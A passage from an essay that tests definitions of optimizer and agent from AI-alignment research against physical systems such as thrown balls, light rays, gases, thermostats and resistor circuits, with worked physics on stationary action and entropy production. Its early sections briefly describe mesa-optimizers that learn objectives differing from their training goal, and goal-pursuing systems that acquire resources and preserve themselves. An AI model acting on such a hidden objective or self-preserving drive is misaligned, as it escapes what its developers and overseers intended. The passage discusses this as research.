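# Variational principles in physics as tests of definitions of optimization and agency

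## What is being tested, and on which physical systems

Physicists can describe the flight of a thrown ball in two ways. In the first, gravity's pull sets the ball's acceleration at each instant, and the acceleration determines where the ball goes next. The second considers the whole flight at once. Physicists fix where and when the flight starts and ends, then calculate a number, called the action, for every path that would join those two points. The ball's real path is one at which the action is stationary, which means that a small change to the path leaves the action unchanged to a first approximation. The physicist Richard Feynman heard about this rule from a high-school teacher and later built *A special lecture* around it, showing students that the rule yields the same motion as Newton's law of force.

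The whole-path description of the ball contains a range of alternatives, a score for each, and an outcome distinguished by its score. People describe an engineer choosing a bridge design in much the same terms. Almost nobody would call the ball an optimizer, but it is harder to state a criterion that excludes it and also settles the question for an unfamiliar system. Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) need such a criterion, and they have proposed several definitions of "optimizer" and "agent". Loosely, an optimizer brings about states that rank high by some measure, while an agent acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Simple physical systems are good tests of these definitions because physicists understand them so well that a strange result is unlikely to come from ignorance about the system.

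### The basic terms

A variational principle is a rule that picks out a system's actual state or path as the one where some quantity is stationary. The best-known example is stationary action, usually called, more loosely, "least action". Feynman cautions that the stationary value need not be a minimum. It can also be a saddle, which is lowest along one direction and highest along another, like a mountain pass. The same caution applies to Fermat's principle in optics, the rule that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. In some situations the time is stationary but not least. Watkins, in *The Nature of the Principle of Least Action in Mechanics*, compares the optical and mechanical principles and argues that formulating mechanics as minimization is elegant but misleading.

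Phase space is the space of all positions and momenta a system can have, where momentum is mass times velocity. A ball that moves only up and down is described by two numbers, its height and its momentum, so its phase space is a plane. A ball free to move in three dimensions needs six numbers, and a gas of a trillion particles needs six trillion. The system's state at any moment is one point in this space, and its history is a curve.

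An attractor is a small set of states toward which a system moves from a wider set, called the basin of attraction. For example, a ball released anywhere on the slopes of a valley eventually comes to rest at the bottom because of friction. The attractor is the state in which the ball is at the bottom with no momentum, and the basin is the set of states from which it ends up there. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth indefinitely without settling.

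In the study of decisions, a policy is a rule that gives a system's output, or the probabilities of its outputs, for each input. A utility function assigns a number to outcomes, with higher numbers meaning more preferred. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid and observes a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. "Go toward the cheese with probability 0.8" is a policy. A function that gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not is a utility function. The policy scores 0.6 on average, and moving at random would score zero. The utility function is a hypothesis about what the mouse's behaviour is for. The policy alone does not settle which hypothesis is right, because the same movements would score just as well on a utility function for reaching whichever side smells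 stronger.

### Systems that nobody has labelled

In an economics textbook, the author specifies which things are agents, such as a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Agents* that the distinction between agents and non-agents is less clear outside the textbook. For instance, goal-directed behaviour may emerge from a reinforcement-learning system as a whole even if none of its components is an agent and its training phases have different goals.

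Neural networks make the problem pressing because their developers do not write the procedure that a trained network carries out. They specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until the network scores well on that objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the resulting procedure might itself be an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and that its objective might differ from the one used in training. In their toy example, a system learns to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. Either objective would produce the same behavior during training, but they would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

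No developer intended the red-seeking objective, so none could have labelled it. Kenton and colleagues add that a system competently pursuing a goal can cause harm in conditions its designers did not anticipate, and that many different goals give a system reason to acquire resources and preserve itself. Sometimes an investigator lacks even a candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects a content recommender of trying to influence its users' preferences but has no clear idea in which direction.

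A definition for these purposes has to apply to a system as an investigator finds it. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail reports that no formal definition of optimization is yet accepted and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Such intuition is a poor basis for inspecting a network with billions of parameters. New proposals continue to appear. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), for example, starts from the problem of mesa-optimizers in seeking a definition of agency.

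### Four families of definition

Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterizations of agents, and there are others, but four families of definitions matter here. Definitions by movement toward target states count a system as optimizing if it moves predictably toward a small set of configurations, as in the formulation Kenton and colleagues quote from Alex Flint. Definitions by usefulness for prediction count a system as an agent to the extent that treating it as pursuing a goal helps an observer predict its behavior. Definitions by adaptation, including the one Kenton and colleagues propose, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Definitions by internal search, such as that of Hubinger and colleagues, count a system as an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented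 inside it.

These families rest on different evidence, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a device and still classify it differently. An observer can apply the prediction criterion to behaviour alone, while Hubinger and colleagues insist that a system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour, makes it an optimizer. Adaptation concerns what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

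### The intentional stance

The prediction family goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and much of the later literature borrows his vocabulary. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will behave as it was designed to. For example, people use an alarm clock's setting to predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. On Dennett's view, a believer just is a system for which this strategy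 yields many reliable predictions.

The strategy works on people, most other mammals and chess computers, and even a little on lightning. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, and used this to work out how to protect a water pump.

Dennett saw the risk that everything would qualify. If we suppose that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, the intentional stance correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that this prediction adds nothing, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people and animals, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason for the difference. An animal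 seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those episodes, but the description "it seeks food" unites them.

On Dennett's account, an observer is free to choose a stance, but how well the stance works is an objective matter. One objection is that the account makes agency depend on how clever the observer is, since a good enough physicist would never need the intentional stance. Dennett responds by imagining Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from the underlying particles. He argues that they would still miss something unless they also saw that countless different movements amount to placing the same order and have the same effect on the market.

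### The test cases

Six physical systems recur in this report. One is a gas that starts in a corner of a sealed box and spreads out. As the gas spreads, its entropy rises. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the gas's large-scale appearance.

| System | What invites talk of optimizing | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown ball | Its path has stationary action | Neither optimizer nor agent |
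| Satellite in orbit | Its path has stationary action, and it keeps circling for years | Neither |
| Light ray | Its path has stationary travel time, often the least | Neither, whatever the wording of Fermat's principle |
| Relaxing gas | It approaches the state of greatest entropy | Neither |
| Ball in a valley | It ends at the bottom from anywhere on the slopes | Neither, though "it seeks the lowest point" sounds natural |
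| Thermostat | With its heater, it keeps a room near a set temperature | Not an agent, but perhaps a modest sort of optimizer |

The ball in flight, the satellite and the light ray obey variational principles without settling anywhere, while the gas and the ball in the valley do settle. Unlike all of these, the thermostat has a sensor and a switch, and somebody built it for a purpose. Stability alone does not mark the boundary people have in mind. *A Matter of Time* (2026) notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a living cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins.

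The judgement on the thermostat is the least secure of the six. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, hold that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, because it only reacts, without evaluating alternatives. They offer this as an appeal to intuition and acknowledge that some accounts count sufficiently complex thermostats as agents. By contrast, an AI classification described in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses the thermostat as the standard example of a "simple reflex agent", a system that follows fixed rules such as "if the temperature drops below the set point, turn on the heat". A definition that admits the thermostat has therefore not obviously failed, and the case is more useful for showing where a definition draws the line and on what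 grounds.

### What a stress test can show

A stress test applies a definition to cases it was not designed for and compares the result with ordinary judgement. The test may reveal a false positive, where the definition admits something that plainly does not belong. Two objects from the alignment literature show how this could happen. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that the human who searched for a tool to do the job did the optimizing. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that blocks a pipe as well as any purpose-built plug, but only because it happens to be the right size.

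A false negative is the opposite error: the definition leaves out something that plainly belongs. The six cases cannot reveal this error directly, since none is a clear-cut agent, but they can lead to it. An author who adds a condition to exclude the thrown ball may also exclude things that belong. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) mentions the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without looking ahead through a tree of moves. Its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, yet "it wants to win at the game of go" is a simple and natural description. Anyone who tightens a definition to exclude the ball should check whether it still includes this network.

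The verdict may also change with the observer's description while the system stays the same. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They give four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying any of these requires the observer to make a choice that the system does not determine. For example, the observer must decide whether a thermostat ends at its casing or includes the heater. The observer must also decide which goals count, because a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and a utility function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour.

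Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then belong to the perspective and not to the system. *Agency in Physics* (2020) accepts something close to that conclusion, in that the agent is whichever system's physical links a given account leaves out. The thermodynamics of compressing a gas is the same whether a person pushes a piston or wind drives air down a mountainside.

A property can depend on a reference frame and still be useful. Velocity depends on one, and physicists can work with it because they have an exact rule for converting one observer's value into another's. Abel and colleagues leave the precise definition of a reference frame to later work and offer no such rule for agency. Without one, if the satellite's classification changes when an observer redraws a boundary or picks different variables, that classification gives little information about the satellite.

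Finally, one may accept a surprising verdict and revise the intuition. Very simple systems with attractors do not look like prime examples of optimization, but Dovetail counts them as optimizers and reserves "agent" for a more interesting class. This can be reasonable if the definition works well elsewhere, because ordinary judgement about unusual cases is fallible. But someone who counts the ball in the valley as an optimizer still needs a reason to exclude a brick, since even a brick has an objective if one allows "1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise", as Hubinger and colleagues note.

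## What the principle of stationary action says

To calculate the action of a path, one starts at each moment with the ball's kinetic energy, which depends on its speed, and subtracts its potential energy, which depends on its height. Physicists call this difference the Lagrangian, L, and the action S is the integral of the Lagrangian over the duration of the path. For a ball of mass m at height x, with a dot standing for rate of change and g for the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared),

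L = ½mẋ² − mgx and S = ∫ L dt.

Suppose that a ball goes straight up and returns to the thrower's hand after a time T. Consider the paths x(t) = a·t(T − t), which all leave the hand and return to it at the right moments and differ only in how high they go. For these paths the integral comes to

S = (mT³/6)(a² − ga).

If a = 0, the ball stays at hand height and the action is zero. If a = g, the ball goes twice as high as a real ball would, and the action is again zero. The action is lowest halfway between, at a = g/2, which is the path a real ball follows. For a one-kilogram ball and a two-second flight, the ball peaks at 4.9 metres and the action is about −32 joule-seconds. *A special lecture* describes the result as a balance. Going higher subtracts more potential energy, but the ball has to move faster to get back in time, which adds kinetic energy.

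### From the whole path to Newton's law

The example compares the real flight with one family of alternatives. To cover all of them, let x(t) be the real path and let x(t) + εη(t) be a nearby one, where η is any smooth function of time and ε is a small number. Every path has to start and finish at the same places and times, so η is zero at both ends. To first order in ε, the action changes by

δS = ε ∫ [(∂L/∂x)η + (∂L/∂ẋ)η̇] dt.

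Here ∂L/∂x is the rate at which L changes with position at a fixed velocity, and ∂L/∂ẋ is the rate at which it changes with velocity at a fixed position. The η̇ is a nuisance, because one cannot choose η and its rate of change independently. Integration by parts moves the time derivative off η and onto the factor beside it. This produces an extra term at the two ends, which vanishes because η is zero there, and leaves

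δS = ε ∫ [∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ)]η dt.

If the action is stationary, this integral is zero for every choice of η. Choose an η that is zero except for a brief bump around one moment. The integral then depends only on the value of the square bracket at that moment, so the bracket must be zero there. Since the bump could have gone anywhere, the bracket is zero throughout the flight:

d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x.

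This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For a particle with potential energy V(x), ∂L/∂ẋ is the momentum mẋ and ∂L/∂x is the force −V′(x). The equation becomes mẍ = −V′(x), or mass times acceleration equals force. For the ball, V = mgx and the acceleration is −g.

The argument also works in reverse. Any path that obeys Newton's law has stationary action, so the two rules allow exactly the same motions for this particle. The bump explains how a condition on a whole flight can be equivalent to a condition on each instant, with no reference to what comes later. Gray and Taylor (2007) state in *When action is not least* that a curve is a possible motion exactly when every sufficiently short piece of it has the least action.

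### Paths whose action is not least

What holds for every short piece need not hold for the whole. To find out whether a stationary action is a minimum, one has to look at the second-order change,

δ²S = (ε²/2) ∫ [mη̇² − V″(x)η²] dt,

where V″ is the curvature of the potential energy. The thrown ball's potential energy rises in a straight line with height, so V″ is zero and no variation can make the integral negative. The ball in vertical flight really does follow a path of least action, however long the flight lasts. It is an unrepresentative example, though, since most potentials curve upward somewhere.

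The harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring, has V = ½kx². With units in which m and k are both 1, its frequency is 1 and a full swing takes 2π, or about 6.28. Take a variation η = sin(nπt/T), which fits n half-waves into the duration T. The action changes by

(ε²T/4)[(nπ/T)² − 1].

At T = 4, the variation with n = 1 changes the action by −0.38ε² and the variation with n = 2 changes it by +1.47ε², so the true path is a saddle point of the action. The formula has no higher-order terms for this oscillator, so increasing ε in the n = 1 variation lowers the action without limit. No path that joins the two endpoints in four units of time therefore has the least action.

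The oscillator's action changes from a minimum to a saddle at T = π, half a full swing. If several identical oscillators leave the same point at the same moment with different speeds, they all meet again after half a swing. Gray and Taylor use the term "kinetic focus" for the event where neighbouring motions from a common start first meet again, and they prove that the action is a minimum for paths that stop before it and a saddle for paths that continue beyond it. Great circles on a sphere behave the same way. A rubber band stretched along one from the north pole snaps back from a sideways pull if it ends before the south pole, but slips round to the shorter route if it extends past it. The kinetic focus comes later for a star bobbing through a thin galactic disc, at four-thirds of the half-swing, and earlier for a particle whose potential energy goes as x⁴, at about 0.65 of the half-swing.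 Neighbouring planetary orbits also separate and meet again, so the satellite behaves like the oscillator here, not like the ball.

The action is never a maximum, at least when the Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy. Adding small, very rapid wiggles to a path is always possible, and it raises the kinetic energy a lot while hardly changing the potential energy. Gray and Taylor note that Lagrange claimed the action can be a maximum, and admit they made the same mistake in earlier work.

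This makes it hard to treat the action as a quantity that the oscillator minimizes. Nothing happens to the spring at T = π, and the weight moves in the same way whether a physicist stops the calculation at 3 or at 4, yet its path has the least action only if the calculation stops at 3.

### Fixing the end and fixing the start

Much of the appearance of purpose comes from how physicists pose the problem. They specify the ball's final position and ask which path leads there, which makes that position resemble a target. They can instead specify the ball's initial position and velocity and solve the Euler–Lagrange equation forward in time. They then get the same motion, but calculate the final position instead of specifying it in advance.

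An initial position and velocity determine one motion, but a pair of endpoints may determine one, several or none. Gray (2009), in *Principle of least action*, shows this with an oscillator that starts at the centre. If it must be at a distance A from the centre a quarter of a swing later, there is exactly one solution. If it must be back at the centre after a full swing, there are infinitely many, one for every amplitude. If it must be anywhere other than the centre after half a swing, there are none. Gray adds that physicists usually have initial conditions in mind and pick the solution that matches them.

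The ball's endpoint differs from a goal because the ball does not steer back toward it after a disturbance. If a gust deflects the ball halfway through its flight, it lands somewhere else, and a physicist who wants to apply the principle to the rest of the flight has to supply the new landing place. For systems with many particles, such as the gas in its box, specifying the final arrangement makes little sense, because that is usually what one wants to find out.

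### Why quantum mechanics yields a stationary path

Classical mechanics gives no further reason why the action should be stationary, but quantum mechanics does. Feynman's 1942 doctoral thesis, published as Feynman (2005), used the principle of least action to reformulate quantum theory. *A special lecture* explains the result, now called the path integral.

To find the probability that a particle gets from one point to another in a given time, one assigns an arrow to every conceivable path between them. The arrows all have the same length, and each points at an angle of S/ħ, where S is the action of its path and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In symbols, each path contributes an amount proportional to e^(iS/ħ). One then lays the arrows tip to tail, and the square of the distance from the first tail to the last tip gives the probability.

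For the one-kilogram ball, S/ħ is around 3 × 10³⁵ radians. A path that peaks one millimetre too high has an arrow turned about 10²⁸ radians relative to that of the classical path, and a very slightly different path has an arrow pointing in a quite different direction. Such arrows cancel when added together. Only the contribution from around the classical path survives, because there a small change of path leaves the action the same to first order and the arrows line up. Within the family of paths x = a·t(T − t), the arrows line up only for paths whose peaks are within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres of the classical path's peak, a distance much smaller than the width of an atomic nucleus.

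The cancellation depends only on the first-order change in the action, so the classical path can be a saddle point as well as a minimum. The classical rule should fail when the cancellation is disturbed. For example, blocking some of the paths near a light ray disturbs it and makes the light spread out, an effect called diffraction. Every path contributes to the sum and none is selected, although the lecture describes a particle as smelling the nearby paths and choosing among them.

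### The dispute over final causes

When Pierre Maupertuis announced a principle of least action in 1744, he meant it as evidence that nature has a final cause, an end for the sake of which things happen. That end was economy, and he called action nature's true expense. Leonhard Euler, who had reached an equivalent principle independently, supported this interpretation for about a decade. Unlike the action defined above, Maupertuis's action adds up mass times speed times distance along the path, ∫mv ds. The modern form of his principle compares paths of equal energy and lets the travel time vary, whereas the version above, which William Rowan Hamilton introduced ninety years later, fixes the time and lets the energy vary.

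Historians have usually attributed the failure of this reading to a general turn against final causes, or to Voltaire's satires. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that the main reason was mathematical. For action to be nature's expense, it has to behave like a budget, natural processes have to minimize it, and the principle has to cover all of them. No single requirement was fatal, but physicists could not make the mathematics satisfy all three at once.

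Nature can economize on a quantity only if that quantity has a meaningful zero and using it up differs from gaining it. Euler himself noticed that changing the sign of the action, or adding a constant to it, makes no difference to the physics. A more serious problem is that ∫mv ds equals ∫mv² dt, because distance is speed times time, so the action is the accumulated total of mv², the quantity that Leibniz held to be conserved. Patrick d'Arcy asked whether nature was saving action or conserving it.

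D'Arcy and Jean d'Alembert also described a counterexample to minimization. When light reflects from a sufficiently curved concave mirror, the actual point of reflection gives a longer route than the points on either side of it. This route is the longest only among routes made of two straight segments that meet on the mirror, and a wiggle in either segment would make it longer still. The example is therefore consistent with Gray and Taylor, who call it an error to say that a light ray's travel time can be a maximum. Some historians regard the mirror as decisive against minimization. Veldman disagrees, because a defender could have replied that nature prefers a minimum wherever the geometry allows one.

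On Veldman's account, the demand for universality ruled out such replies. Maupertuis wanted the principle to cover levers and collisions as well as light, but bodies at rest have no path to minimize over, and in a collision the unknowns are the velocities afterwards, so he wrote a separate version for each. In 1753 Euler tried to prove that the version for bodies at rest and the version for motion were equivalent. At a crucial step he assumed that what is minimal at each instant is minimal over the whole path, reasoning that nature intends to be sparing. The oscillator is a counterexample. The proof also gave a constant minus the action instead of the action, and Euler remarked that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is of no consequence in nature, even though his proof had relied on nature being sparing. After 1753 he stopped defending the teleological reading. As far as Veldman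 knows, he never retracted it in print, so the claim that the mathematics changed his mind rests partly on his silence. Lagrange was blunter and called the principle a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

The episode refuted the specific claim that nature is economical. A more cautious view, which goes back to Leibniz, requires only that the quantity be at an extreme, either a minimum or a maximum. This view is consistent with both the mirror and the change of sign, but saddle points are still a problem for it because they are neither minima nor maxima.

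Yemima Ben-Menahem, a philosopher of science, holds that quantum theory shows the principle involves no purposes. According to Glick, in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, her reasoning is roughly that the principle follows from the path integral as a limiting case, and the path integral involves no purposes. Glick doubts almost every step. The derivation lets ħ shrink to zero, which it does not do in reality. Agreement between two theories in a limit does not settle which of them explains the other. The paths run through the abstract space of a system's possible configurations, so talk of their "interfering" may be only a metaphor. If it is, the path integral supplies no causal mechanism to replace the purpose. Even if the principle follows from something deeper, it might still describe a real dependence of the present on the future.

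The point about symmetry seems the weakest of these. Quantum theory predicts diffraction, where the classical rule fails, and explains why the classical path can be either a minimum or a saddle point of the action, whereas the classical rule doesn't explain the path integral. The point about derived principles is stronger, but it only helps a defender of teleology if the classical principle already involved a purpose.

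Glick finds little sign of a goal in the principle. In a standard explanation by purpose, the end state is what the activity is for. In an action explanation, both endpoints are premises, and nothing makes the final one good for the system. The only possible goal would be the stationary value itself, which is a feature of an entire history, not a state the system could reach. Glick also objects that the selected path is not best in any obvious sense, because the action could just as well be a maximum. For ordinary Lagrangians the action can't be a maximum, but it can be at a saddle point, which supports the objection equally well.

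Glick's own proposal is that stationary action is a constraint in the philosopher Marc Lange's sense. Conservation of energy is an example of such a constraint. It does not cause a pendulum to slow as it rises, but it limits what any force could make the pendulum do, and it would presumably still hold if the forces of nature were different. If stationary action works the same way, explanations based on it would be neither causal nor teleological. As evidence, Glick argues that the principle is similarly resilient, since it outlasted Newton's mechanics and also holds in relativity, which led Max Planck to rank it highest among physical laws.

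This resilience may be unremarkable, because the Lagrangian can be changed to fit new laws. The relativistic Lagrangian is not kinetic minus potential energy, and *A special lecture* acknowledges that physicists find the right function by trial and error, which it compares to finding the laws of motion in the first place. If nearly every law of motion has a Lagrangian, the principle can survive many changes of law. Glick acknowledges that resilience is hard to make precise. How much the resilience matters depends on which laws of motion have a Lagrangian.

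### Which motions have a Lagrangian

Mathematicians call this the inverse problem of the calculus of variations. The task is to find a Lagrangian that yields given equations of motion, or to show that none exists. In 1941 Jesse Douglas gave necessary and sufficient conditions, known as the Helmholtz conditions, for a solution to exist. Some systems in several dimensions do not satisfy these conditions. The standard principle also does not cover certain constraints on velocity, such as a wheel rolling without slipping. But many more systems have a Lagrangian than one might expect.

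It is natural to think that friction would be an obstacle, and in the usual form of the principle it is. Kinetic minus potential energy gives the motion of a conservative system, one that loses no energy to friction and whose dynamics preserve phase-space volume. The ball in the valley is a dissipative system: it loses energy to its surroundings, so that many starting states end in few. Near the bottom it behaves as a damped oscillator,

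mẍ + cẋ + kx = 0,

where c measures the friction. This equation as it stands is not an Euler–Lagrange equation. Multiply it by e^(ct/m), however, and it becomes one, for the Lagrangian

L = e^(ct/m)(½mẋ² − ½kx²).

But the Lagrangian now depends explicitly on time. It is also identical to the Lagrangian of a different system, a frictionless oscillator whose mass and spring stiffness both grow exponentially. Gray notes that every one-dimensional dissipative system has a Lagrangian.

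The physicist Harry Bateman's method avoids the time dependence by adding a second variable, y:

L = mẋẏ + (c/2)(xẏ − ẋy) − kxy.

Varying y gives the damped equation for x. Varying x gives the same equation for y with the sign of the friction reversed, so y describes an imaginary oscillator whose swings grow as the real ones die away. The same method works for any differential equation. If the equation is written as E = 0, the Lagrangian is y times E, where y is a new variable, and varying y returns E = 0. Every system that obeys differential equations therefore has an action principle of a sort, much as every behaviour maximizes some utility function if one may choose the function freely.

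Where a Lagrangian exists, it is not unique. One can multiply it by a constant, including −1, which turns a principle of least action into one of greatest action. For a free particle, the square of the kinetic energy works as well as the kinetic energy. One can also add the rate of change of any function of position and time, because this shifts the action of every path between the same endpoints by the same amount. Adding the rate of change of mgtx to the thrown ball's Lagrangian gives

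L = ½mẋ² + mgtẋ.

The Euler–Lagrange equation is again ẍ = −g, but the formula no longer contains the potential energy. The balance between height and speed that made the flight sound like a sensible compromise comes from one way of writing the Lagrangian, not from the flight itself. Physicists narrow the choice of Lagrangian by adding conditions, such as requiring it to keep its form for observers in steady relative motion. These conditions are reasonable, but an observer could not infer them from the ball's trajectory alone.

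The fact that a system has an action principle therefore carries almost no information about it, and does not identify something that the system is trying to make small. An ordinary principle, with kinetic minus potential energy, no explicit dependence on time and no invented partners, is more informative. It implies that energy is conserved and that a cloud of possible states keeps its volume as it moves through phase space, though its shape can change. A wide set of starting states cannot shrink into a small one, so there can be no attractor. The damped Lagrangians allow the real cloud to shrink only by including a mathematical quantity that expands to compensate. In the time-dependent one, the quantity used as momentum is e^(ct/m) times the real momentum, and its growth exactly offsets the shrinkage of the real cloud. In Bateman's, the imaginary partner spreads out as the ball settles.

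An ordinary action principle in a system's real variables is therefore evidence against the kind of behaviour that most resembles pursuit of a goal, which is returning to the same state after a disturbance. After a gentle push, the satellite stays in a slightly different orbit, while the ball in the valley comes back.

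## Claims that nature maximizes entropy or its production

The gas in its box seems to contradict the rule that a system with an ordinary action principle has no attractor. Its particles lose no energy to friction, yet the gas spreads out from any corner and stays spread out. In 1865 the physicist Rudolf Clausius described this tendency by writing that the universe "strives" (*strebt*) towards a maximum of entropy. Scientists have since made similar-sounding claims about entropy, but each rests on a different comparison.

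| Claim | What it compares | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Second law of thermodynamics | Earlier and later states of an isolated system | A real tendency |
| Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle | Probabilities that an observer could assign | A rule for inference |
| Prigogine's minimum entropy production | Steady and unsteady flows near equilibrium | A theorem with narrow conditions |
| Maximum entropy production | Possible steady states or paths far from equilibrium | Contested |

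### The second law and Jaynes's rule

According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Counting arrangements explains why. If a hundred particles move independently around a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, and each extra particle halves that chance. A gas that starts in a corner spreads out because nearly all the arrangements available to it are spread out.

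Counting states also removes the apparent contradiction. The cloud of possible states keeps its volume as it stretches into ever finer threads, which reach almost everywhere in phase space. The gas wanders through the great majority of its possible states, which an observer who records only temperature and density cannot tell apart. It never converges on a small set of states, which counts against calling the whole universe an optimizing system. If someone could reverse every particle's velocity at once, the gas would return to the corner where it started.

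The tendency of entropy to increase is real, but it doesn't determine the route or the speed. Petrol vapour and air can sit together for years without burning, although burning would raise their entropy. On a small scale, entropy sometimes decreases. According to the fluctuation theorem, a result from the 1990s, a process is e^(σ/k) times as likely to create an amount of entropy σ as to destroy it, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For σ = 10k, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. For anything large enough to see, nobody will ever observe a decrease.

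Jaynes's principle concerns an observer's probabilities, not a physical process. Arima and Ruggeri (2024), in *The Maximum Entropy Principle in Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, trace its modern form to 1957, when the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed it as a general approach to statistical inference. Suppose we know only that a die's throws average 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. Many sets of probabilities fit this average. Jaynes's rule is to choose the set with the greatest entropy, −Σ p ln p, because that choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the average. For this die, the probability of throwing n is proportional to e^(0.37n), which gives a one about 5% of the time and a six about 35%.

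The rule does not imply that the die is maximizing anything. If the die's actual frequencies differ from the prediction, the observer has missed a relevant fact, such as a weight near one corner, and the rule is not refuted. For this reason, the rule is useful well outside physics. MacDermott and colleagues, for instance, use it to predict behaviour from a utility function.

### A circuit with both a minimum and a maximum

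Entropy production is the rate at which a process creates entropy. For a resistor, it is the electrical power it turns into heat, divided by its temperature. If all the resistors in a circuit have the same temperature, comparing entropy production is the same as comparing the power turned into heat.

Let a current of 3 amperes divide between two resistors in parallel, one of 1 ohm and one of 2 ohms. If a current I goes through the 1-ohm resistor, the circuit dissipates

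P = I² + 2(3 − I)² = 6 + 3(I − 2)² watts.

When 3 amps flow through a 1-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor in parallel, the current splits 2 to 1 and the resistors dissipate 6 watts. An even split would dissipate 6.75 watts, and sending all the current through the 2-ohm resistor would dissipate 18. If both resistors are at the same temperature, the 2 to 1 split produces less entropy than any other, so not every physical system maximizes entropy production.

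The circuit is an example of minimum entropy production, a principle that the chemist Ilya Prigogine developed for systems near equilibrium. "Near" here means that flows are proportional to the forces driving them, as in Ohm's law. If some of the external forces or flows are held fixed, the steady state is the state with the least entropy production.

In *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles*, Bruers also obtains a maximum, by fixing the voltage of such a circuit instead of the current. If a 2-volt battery replaces the 3-ampere source, the currents are still 2 and 1 amperes. They dissipate 6 watts, more than any other pair of currents for which the battery's power equals the heat, 2(I₁ + I₂) = I₁² + 2I₂². Two equal currents that meet this condition, for example, dissipate 5.33 watts. As with the action, the kind of extremum depends on what the physicist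 holds fixed and which alternatives they allow.

The circuit could not pass through the alternative states in this second comparison. Two equal currents would require different voltages across resistors that share the same terminals. Bruers considers the minimum principle stronger because it also describes how a circuit changes on its way to the steady state. But it requires nearly equal temperatures as well as proportional flows, and the physicist Rolf Landauer pointed out that it fails for a resistor in series with a coil. Connecting a battery to that circuit makes the current rise from zero to its steady value, and the dissipation rises with it.

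### Paltridge's climate and Dewar's derivation

In the 1970s the atmospheric physicist Garth Paltridge proposed that the Earth's climate settles into the state with the greatest entropy production. The tropics absorb more sunlight than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry some of the heat poleward. A flow of heat F from a region at temperature T₁ to a colder one at T₂ creates entropy at the rate F(1/T₂ − 1/T₁). This rate is zero when there is no flow, and also when the flow is large enough to make the two temperatures equal. The maximum lies between these extremes. If the temperature difference falls linearly as the flow increases, the maximum is roughly where the flow has halved that difference.

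Paltridge used this maximum in place of a detailed calculation of the winds. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, report that the resulting temperatures agree approximately with measurements, and that researchers have made similar calculations for Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. The match is striking for so little input, but Bruers knew of no satisfying theory behind it and allowed that it might be a coincidence. It is also doubtful that the climate models maximize total entropy production, because according to *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014), they count only the part that comes from energy flowing across boundaries.

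Roderick Dewar tried to supply the theory by applying Jaynes's method to histories instead of states. In *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003) and a second paper two years later, Dewar considered all the microscopic paths that a driven system could follow and assigned them the probabilities that maximize entropy under the known constraints. Dewar used these probabilities to derive the fluctuation theorem and then a rule that selects the steady state with the greatest entropy production.

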